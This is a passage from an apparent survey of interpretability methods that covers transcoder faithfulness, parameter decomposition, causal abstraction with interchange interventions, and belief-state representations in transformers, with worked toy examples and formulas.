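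$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t} \Big\rangle ,$$

which is the inner product of what the source writes before the target's layer and what the target reads. A full set of meaningful global weights would amount to a wiring diagram of the replacement model.

Interference makes the weights hard to read. Features in superposition overlap, so nearly every pair has some connection. Many large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found many such pairs even among the largest positive weights. Many of the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game were to features with no clear relation to games.

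One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st} .$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If two features are never active together, the average in the numerator is zero and the connection disappears. This made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret, but it also gave high rankings to some tiny weights between features that often occur together. It also hides inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active alongside it.

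Restricting the domain works better. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections made arithmetical sense. Outside such narrow domains, even matching nodes between graphs is hard. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Such features tended to be more specific in larger transcoders.

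### Two toy models of unfaithful transcoders

A graph can also misrepresent the one computation it covers. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by suppressing features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Agreement was reasonable one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effects nearly have to match the graph, so the test is informative mainly about indirect effects.

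Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can imitate a layer by a different method. The layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder gained a feature that recognises $p$ and outputs all of it, $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$, although the original layer processes $p$ like any other input. The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the memorised description of $p$ needs only one active feature, while the true description needs three.

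The two mechanisms give the same output at $p$ but respond differently to small changes. In the original, raising $x_2$ does not affect $y_1$, whereas in the memorising feature it raises $y_1$. Olah added a penalty for such differences in the derivatives, and the memorising feature disappeared. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that the derivatives should match perfectly in a real model, because superposition would blur them.

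The second toy model shows a transcoder removing an entire step. It comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at ICML 2026. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

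$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly with eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false. The eight features form a lookup table that writes the second layer's output directly from the inputs. In the actual network, the answer depends on the second layer reading $e$ to $h$, and cutting that connection destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders, by contrast, recovered the two steps.

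The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it increases much less for an extra decoder than for an extra active feature. A true description would need another active feature in the second layer, while the lookup table only needs the features that are already active to write to one more place. The penalty joins a feature's decoder vectors into one vector before measuring their length, so four decoders of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt 4 = 2$, whereas four separate features with one such decoder each would have a total length of 4.

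### Does this happen in language models?

If it does, cross-layer transcoders should concentrate their features in the early layers. In GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had roughly even numbers across layers. In graphs for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 2, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the direct contribution grew steadily with depth. Zhuo and colleagues also found more active features in the early layers of Qwen3-8B-Base than the difficulty of reconstructing those layers would suggest.

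The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which Gemma 2 has memorised. In the cross-layer graph for "sell", the model appears to look the word up from the tokens of the licence. The per-layer graph includes a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which has no counterpart in the cross-layer graph. The feature was active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing it changed "sell" to "selling". This is good evidence that the cross-layer graph omits something the model uses, but it does not establish that the per-layer account is right in general, because nobody knows the true circuit.

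In an online discussion of these results, one reader asked why the lookup table was wrong if a single layer could compute the function. The reply was that this network uses two steps, and a transcoder is supposed to show how the network solves the task. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input but use different steps.

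A third objection was that the licence example shows only one missing feature. The reply was that the training objective makes such omissions likely. The most obvious remedy is to penalize each decoder separately, but a reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how features were spread across layers. Letting features write across layers contributes to the omissions, but it also shortens the repetitive chains that make per-layer graphs hard to read.

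### Parts of the weights as nodes

Building nodes from the model's own weights avoids imitation altogether. In transformers whose weights are mostly zero, researchers can try to interpret single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the function of 12% to 31% of these weights can be captured in one short description. In ordinary networks, researchers can look for larger units with parameter decomposition, which writes the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed on any given input.

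The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version that needs less compute, and tested it on toy models. This version switches off random combinations of components to find which ones matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a third version, VPD, to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD also searches for the combinations that do the most damage when switched off.

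Each weight matrix becomes a sum of subcomponents,

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta ,$$

where $V_c$ is a direction that the subcomponent reads, $U_c$ is the direction it writes, and $\Delta$ is a small leftover. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. For every token, a separate network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same.

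The output has to stay intact under every such combination of factors, not just when all unimportant parts are removed at once. If two components cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. The same rule discourages invented components, such as one for each memorised example. These would count as unimportant on other inputs, where switching some of them back on would spoil the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their features.

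The main decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which 205 mattered for an average token. With all of them switched on, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the important ones raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the level the original had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood 20 steps of a search for damaging combinations fairly well but broke down completely after 160. At equal sparsity, it disturbed the model less than transcoders did with their standard training, but not when both had the same training objective.

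For a notation, the most useful result concerns attention, which transcoders leave out. The QK matrix of head $h$ splits into pairs of subcomponents:

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h} \cdot U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\, V_{K,c'}^\top .$$

The formula leaves out the rotation that encodes distance. One query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and related verbs, and one key subcomponent responds to "it", so together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair favours recent tokens in several heads at once. A description that assigns this behaviour to a single "previous-token head" would leave out the other heads' contributions.

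These nodes are parts of the model's own weights and stay the same across prompts, but the graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues draw between them describe individual prompts. A summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the search for damaging combinations was important for finding the right nodes, and suggests that subnetworks found by other methods may be less faithful than they appear. One of the researchers acknowledged in a discussion of the work that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

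## Causal models mapped onto a network

In causal abstraction, the description of a network includes a mapping from the description's variables to the network's activations. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a causal model and assign activations to each variable. They then check whether changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

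### Models, interventions and abstraction

A deterministic causal model consists of variables, each with a set of allowed values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing everything else in order. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and ignores its mechanism, so everything downstream uses the new value. A neural network fits this definition, with one variable for each neuron's activation and mechanisms that come from the weights.

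Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a small causal model $H$ is a faithful simplification of a large one $L$, such as a network. In their notation, $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The small model is an abstraction of the large one if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

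for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, an experimenter intervenes in the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and runs the small model. Both routes must give every high-level variable the same value.

In the simplest case, the alignment map gives each high-level variable its own group of neurons, ignores the remaining neurons, and assigns each possible activation of a group to one of the variable's values. This can go wrong if activations with different effects are assigned to the same value. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces the theory to a medical example of this mistake. Total cholesterol seemed both to raise and to lower the risk of heart disease, because the total combines two kinds of cholesterol with different effects.

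The same mistake can happen in a network. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which three hidden neurons compute the larger of two positive numbers:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z = \tfrac12 (y_1 + y_2 + y_3).$$

They drop $y_3$, merge $y_1$ and $y_2$, and reduce the merged variable to one bit, which is true if $x_1 \ge x_2$. The small model then outputs $x_1$ if the bit is true and $x_2$ otherwise. They present it as an abstraction, and it gives the right answer on every run without an intervention, but it fails under intervention. On the inputs 1 and 3, both the network and the small model output 3. If an experimenter replaces $y_1$ and $y_2$ with their values on the inputs 5 and 2, which are 3 and 0, the bit becomes true and the small model outputs 1, but the network outputs $\tfrac12(3+0+4) =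 3.5$. The bit omits the size of the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which the network uses.

The same merge works in a network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The network performs hierarchical equality, a task that presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Its first layer has the same two difference neurons for each pair, and the later layers use only the sum of those two neurons. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, a difference can only have size 0 or 1, so every activation that represents "these differ" has the same effect on the later layers. Merging those activations therefore discards nothing that affects the output.

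### An interchange intervention on induction

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the activations that stand for one variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the small model and checks whether the network's output matches the small model's. The activation values come from another run because freely chosen values could put the network into states that no input produces.

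For induction, let $M$ be the token that followed the earlier copy of the last token, and let the small model output $M$. $M$ is "r" for the base "k r m k" and "t" for the source "m t k m". In the idealised two-head network, the induction head's output at the last position represents $M$. Copying this output from the source run into the base run should change the prediction from "r" to "t", even though the base text contains no "t".

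A success here shows where the network keeps the answer but gives no information about how the network found it. Copying the network's entire final vector would pass the same test. To test the method, the model needs the marks that the previous-token head writes. Let $P_i$ be the token before position $i$, so that $M$ is the token at the position whose mark matches the last token. Copying $P_2$ and $P_3$ from the source "r k t r" swaps the base's two marks, as in the earlier example, but with values that a real input produces:

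| Run | $P_2$ | $P_3$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base "k r m k" | k | r | r |
| Source "r k t r" | r | k | k |
| Base with $P_2$ and $P_3$ from the source | r | k | m |

Neither run predicts "m" on its own, and "m" does not appear in the source. If the network outputs "m" after the swap, this is good evidence that it uses the marks to choose a position.

Under causal abstraction, the backward scan still counts as a faithful description of the two-head network, even though it has the variable $M$ but no marks, because an abstraction may leave out variables. Interventions on the marks cannot be translated into interventions on the scan's variables, so the definition does not require the scan to predict their effects.

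### Counting agreements

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the small model predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

Suppose the inputs have the form "a b c a", where a, b and c are different letters from k, r, m and t. There are 24 inputs and $24 \times 24 = 576$ ordered pairs of base and source. If the network gives the predicted answer on 504 of the pairs (an invented figure), its IIA is 87.5%. However, base and source have the same $M$ in 144 of the pairs, so a swap that did nothing would score 25%. If the network got all 144 of those right, it got 360 of the other 432 right, or 83%. When the base and the source are the same input, IIA is the match accuracy of the two models.

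The number of possible tests grows quickly. Hierarchical equality with three shapes has 81 inputs, and swapping two variables from two different sources gives $81^3 = 531{,}441$ combinations. In larger tasks, researchers have to test a sample of the combinations.

Geiger and colleagues define graded faithfulness by three choices: how to measure the similarity of two results, how often to test each intervention, and how to combine the similarities into one number. Two published scores are comparable only if they match on all three. IIA, one of many possible scores, marks each result as right or wrong and takes the average. If a swap raises the probability of "t" from 1% to 40% but leaves "r" at 45%, it fails completely under IIA but would get some credit under a score based on probabilities. Taking the worst case instead of the average would suit uses where a single wrong prediction is a serious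 problem.

### Learning where a variable is

Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but found a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by training. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable should occupy. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the swap produces

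$$h' = h_b + \Pi\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto a subspace with that many dimensions. The network continues from $h'$, and gradient descent adjusts the subspace until the outputs match those of the small model as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations stores $M$ and their difference stores something else. The activations are (3, 1) on the base input and (1, 5) on the source input. Swapping only the sum changes it from 4 to 6 and keeps the difference at 2, which gives (4, 2). Replacing either neuron alone would change both quantities.

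Zhang describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which replaces the remaining brute-force steps of the search with learned parameters. Its developers applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the simple task of deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. They found activations that matched true-or-false variables in a proposed algorithm, and the match held when they varied the inputs and the context.

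### One vocabulary for several methods

Geiger and colleagues use the same definitions to restate many of the methods that interpretability researchers already use.

| Method | Restatement as causal abstraction |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | An interchange intervention |
| Path patching | A nested interchange intervention, in which one component receives the value it would have had if only certain earlier components had changed |
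| Ablation | A model with an input, an output and a switch that records whether a part is disabled |
| Sparse autoencoder | An approximately reversible recoding of the activations, in which each new coordinate is a feature |
| Steering | An intervention whose values need not come from any run, paired with a high-level change in behaviour |

The restatements show which claims each method can support. The model for an ablation has no variable for the concept under study, so an ablation can show that a part matters but not how the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder would be an exact recoding only if it reconstructed the activations perfectly, which never happens in practice. Steering, which usually means adding a fixed vector to the activations, can push them to values that no input produces. It can even change a part of the activations that is the same for every input, which an interchange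 intervention would leave unchanged. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering can reveal how to control a network's reasoning without revealing how the network reasons. Causal scrubbing also fits the scheme, although it never intervenes on the small model.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS considers only linear recodings of a layer, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. Geiger and colleagues deliberately kept the definition general, arguing that a theory should not start from assumptions about how networks store information, and that experiments could show whether a particular way of dividing up the activations was useful.

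Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the recoding, the test accepts everything. For any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network, at least for swaps whose values come from real inputs. The assumptions are:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of finite texts is.
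2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers at the start of training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

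The second and third assumptions help explain why the theorem is plausible. If each activation vector comes from only one input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover that input and compute from it the value of any variable in any algorithm. If every output is reachable, the map can also turn each swap into a vector that produces the required output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example of how recoding can create a variable. Suppose a system for hierarchical equality has two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer, computed from all four objects at once. Nothing in the system compares the second pair separately, but that pair matches exactly when $D_1 = D_2$, so one can recode $(D_1, D_2)$ reversibly as $(D_1,\ D_1{=}D_2)$. In the new variables, the system compares each pair separately and then compares the results.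 The corresponding interventions are awkward, because setting the new variable for the first pair means fixing $D_1$ and also replacing the function that computes $D_2$.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether maps like those in the theorem can be learned in practice. They compared single neurons, linear maps and non-linear maps, and used reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. They trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm that compares both pairs became much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the variables are easiest to find.

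On a copy of the network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of more than 80% in the first layer, in the best of five runs. This copy had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the computation. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task, also studied in GPT-2 small, of choosing between two names. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, IIA was about 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm almost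 perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

Linear maps gave more plausible results. Their IIA rose as the largest model learned the task, and came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. Using only linear maps works if networks store variables in linear subspaces, but such a search assumes this and cannot establish it. If a network stores a variable some other way, the search will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly reject a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that their results favour linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

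Evidence for the linear assumption is mixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and they know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so no linear subspace holds a single position.

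### Replies from defenders

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They place the theorem in an older philosophical debate, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of "implementing a computation" make the idea trivial. They first reply that even a contrived map lets a researcher control the network exactly, at least in principle, in terms of the algorithm's variables. They think this is enough for implementation, but distinguish implementation from good explanation.

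Their second reply is that an explanation is good mainly because it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing each pair, the same skill should work with arrows once the child can tell "up" from "down". Variables that are part of how a system works should extend to new cases like this, while variables that exist only because of an elaborate map probably won't. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task.

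A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their non-linear map failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. They also accept that generalisation should play a central part in causal analysis. An ordinary held-out test is too weak for this, however, because the maps for random networks scored well on unseen examples of the same kind. The test inputs have to differ in content from the training inputs, and nobody has established by how much.

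Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that contrived maps are hard to find, and say that reversible networks could not even learn them. The second claim overstates the evidence, because it applies to only one of the three algorithms for hierarchical equality, in which the internal variable is a copy of the first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small. They learned nearly perfect maps for the other two algorithms.

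The argument from generalisation is the strongest of the three, but making it means accepting the main point of the dilemma, that without some further restriction on the map or the test, a high IIA does not show that a network uses an algorithm. Sun and Toneva likewise treat a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation.

### Several descriptions of one network

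Limiting the maps would not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual standards of interpretability determine a unique explanation of a network's behaviour. They borrow the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

Researchers can start with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or start with a candidate algorithm and then look for it in the network, as DAS does. To check both approaches thoroughly, one group of researchers trained networks small enough for a computer to list all the candidate explanations. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two inputs.

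Neither approach gave a unique result. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms, and both reached an IIA of 100%, each at several places in the network. This can happen because there is more than one way to build XOR. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is true.

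These alignments used groups of neurons without transforming their activations, so a rule that permits only linear maps would still allow them. But the networks and tasks are tiny, and it is unclear how far the result generalizes to language models. An algorithm with more intermediate variables has to pass more tests, but a larger network also has more possible locations for each variable.

Some of this variety is harmless. The models of induction with and without marks are both correct, because one is a less detailed version of the other. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locations. They say researchers could respond by no longer expecting a unique explanation and asking only that an explanation support prediction or control, by adopting stricter standards, or by requiring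 an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

### What a description has to include

These results mean that a notation has to include the alignment map, the class of maps the researcher chose it from, and the interventions used to fit and test it, as well as the algorithm and the score. The statement "This network computes $M$, with an IIA of 98%" could describe a trained network or a random one, depending on the map.

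For induction, an entry might state that the output of a certain head at the last position stands for $M$, that a linear map with eight dimensions extracts $M$, and that the researcher fitted the map on one set of tokens and tested it on another. It could also report the score of the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the two scores are similar, the result comes from the fitted map rather than from anything the network learned in training.

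The description's length should also include the map. An eight-layer reversible network takes far more bits to write down than the one-variable algorithm it aligns, so a measure that ignores the map makes a complicated explanation look simple. Researchers who train probes, small models that read a property from a network's activations, faced the same problem earlier. According to Sutter and colleagues, these researchers tried controlling for memorisation, plotting accuracy against complexity and minimising description length, but never agreed on a solution.

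Even a complete entry of this kind would have trouble with superposition. The definition gives each variable its own coordinates, and a reversible recoding of an $n$-dimensional layer has only $n$ coordinates. If the layer stores more than $n$ features, they cannot all be separate variables. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by using more features than dimensions, but their recoding is not exact. Méloux and colleagues also warn that the activations for different variables may overlap in real networks, contrary to what IIA assumes.

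### Loops and inputs of any length

Causal graphs are a poor notation for algorithms that work on inputs of any length, because each graph has a fixed set of variables. The model of induction above has four input tokens, so a text with five would need a different graph.

Geiger and colleagues show that the theory itself can handle algorithms that loop over lists of any length. Their example is bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their model has infinitely many variables, including one for every position in every pass. Variables that a short list does not need take a blank value. Nobody could draw the whole graph, but a few rules, which amount to a short program, define the mechanisms for all positions and passes.

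A graph also omits much of what matters about attention. In the model of induction, every token in the text has an arrow to $M$ because changing any of them can change $M$. A model that returns the most frequent token would have the same arrows. The graph does not show the mechanism, which contains the rule for choosing a position.

Writing the model as a program and deriving the graph from it makes both problems smaller. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow any program to serve as a causal model, as long as someone specifies its variables and what it means to intervene on them. For a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, the variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at a fixed symbol. The three-line RASP program for induction can also be read this way. For each input length, it expands into a graph with one `prev` variable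 at every position, and these variables are the marks $P_i$. The program is finite, covers all lengths and makes the matching rule explicit.

The alignment map also has to be a rule, such as "the same subspace at every position", because finding the subspace for `prev` at position 4 is no evidence about position 40 until someone tests the same subspace there. Bubble sort may need more passes as the list gets longer, but a transformer's depth is fixed, so a causal model that uses at least one layer per pass can match the network only up to some length. Reading the program as a causal model makes this limit visible, because the expanded graph for a list beyond that length has more steps than the network has layers.

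## Probabilistic programs and sums of weak rules

The causal model of induction outputs a single token, but a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A probabilistic program can describe the whole distribution. It is ordinary code that can also make random choices, such as flipping a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. It can also condition on an observation, which means keeping only the runs that agree with it.

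### Induction with a coin flip

Written this way, induction might be:

```
def next_token(text):
    copied = token_after_earlier_match(text)
    if copied is not None and flip(0.8):
        return copied
    return draw(bigram[text[-1]])
```

The bigram table holds the probability of each token given only the one before it. Suppose that after "k" it gives "m" 0.5, "t" 0.3, and "r" and "k" 0.1 each. On "k r m k", the program can output "r" either by copying it or by drawing it from the table, so

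$$P(\text{r}) = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82 .$$

Conditioning works backwards from the output. If the program returned "r", the probability that it copied the token is $0.8/0.82$, or about 98%.

One can score the program by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its probabilities $q$ from the network's probabilities $p$, $\sum_x p(x)\log_2\big(p(x)/q(x)\big)$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

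| Next token | Network (invented figures) | Program |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| m | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| t | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| k | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Here the divergence is about 0.06 bits, and the average over many prompts would be the program's score. Match accuracy is much coarser, since it would count this prompt as a success even if the program gave "r" a probability of 0.999. A deterministic program that always returns "r" has an infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to tokens that have nonzero probability under the network.

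A low divergence does not show that the network computes its output the way the program does. The network computes the same logits every time it reads the text, and its components all add to those logits, rather than one being chosen at random to produce the output. If an induction head added 3.7 to the logit of "r" on top of the bigram logits, "r" would also have a probability of about 0.82. The two methods give different results when the copied token rarely follows "k". If the bigram probability of "r" were 0.001, the coin-flip program would still give it about 80%, but adding 3.7 to its logit would give it only about 4%.

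The number 0.8 is also ambiguous. In the program above, it describes how the network weighs two possibilities. An analyst might instead write 0.8 to mean they are 80% sure that a head copies tokens. Further study should move that number towards 0 or 1, because the head either copies or does not. Or 0.8 might be the share of texts in some collection on which the head copies, and a different collection would give a different number. Separate lines of research deal with these three meanings.

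### Belief states in the residual stream

The evidence that networks handle probabilities internally comes mostly from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a very simple probabilistic program, a loop that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. If the row vector $\eta$ holds these probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting token $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$, then seeing $x$ changes the belief state to

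$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

For example, one process repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. It emits the 0 from state $S_0$, the 1 from $S_1$ and the random bit from $S_R$.

| Tokens seen | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
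| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows predict the same next token but have different belief states, so their predictions differ after one more token. If another 0 follows "1 0", the next token must be 1, whereas a 0 at the start leaves a one-in-three chance of a second 0. A network that stored only its next-token prediction would lose this distinction.

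In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear map from the transformers' activations to the correct belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fractal disappeared.

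A second process emits two random bits and then their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states predict the same next token. Distances between activations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The belief states could be read only from all layers together, so a notation that ties each variable to one layer would miss them. Shai and colleagues established what the vectors contain, as McCoy and colleagues did with fillers and roles, but did not test whether the network computes the update rule.

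*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer with 2.68 million parameters whose predictions stayed close to those of exact inference on sequences up to 2.5 times as long as those in training. This suggests that the model learned a general procedure rather than memorising cases, but it is evidence about the model's outputs, not its internal computation.

Belief states may also break into parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, merged the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens. Each process has a three-dimensional state. Tracking all combinations would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$. The trained networks used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. When the processes were not fully independent, the networks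 still learned the separate version first, although it predicted less well, and added dimensions later. This is encouraging for a notation, because a description could list five small variables instead of one large one. In these processes, though, each part's belief state corresponds exactly to a prediction of that part's next output, so the experiment cannot show whether the network stores belief states or predictions.

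All of these networks learned from the process they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six ordinary open-weight language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear maps recovered the belief state from the activations with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

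A high $R^2$ is weak evidence by itself. For three of the four process families, belief states computed from recent tokens were also surprisingly readable when the letters had little or no dependence on each other. Balcells and colleagues therefore rely on the gap in $R^2$ between real and simplified sequences, which they found for most of their processes.

They also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those their fitted map assigns to a different belief state. In the last third of the layers, this moved the model's output close to the prediction implied by the new belief state, while inserting a random belief state did not. Since a belief state determines the next-token probabilities, the replacement could have worked just by changing a stored next-token prediction. It remains unresolved whether the models use the additional information in the belief state to predict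 later tokens.

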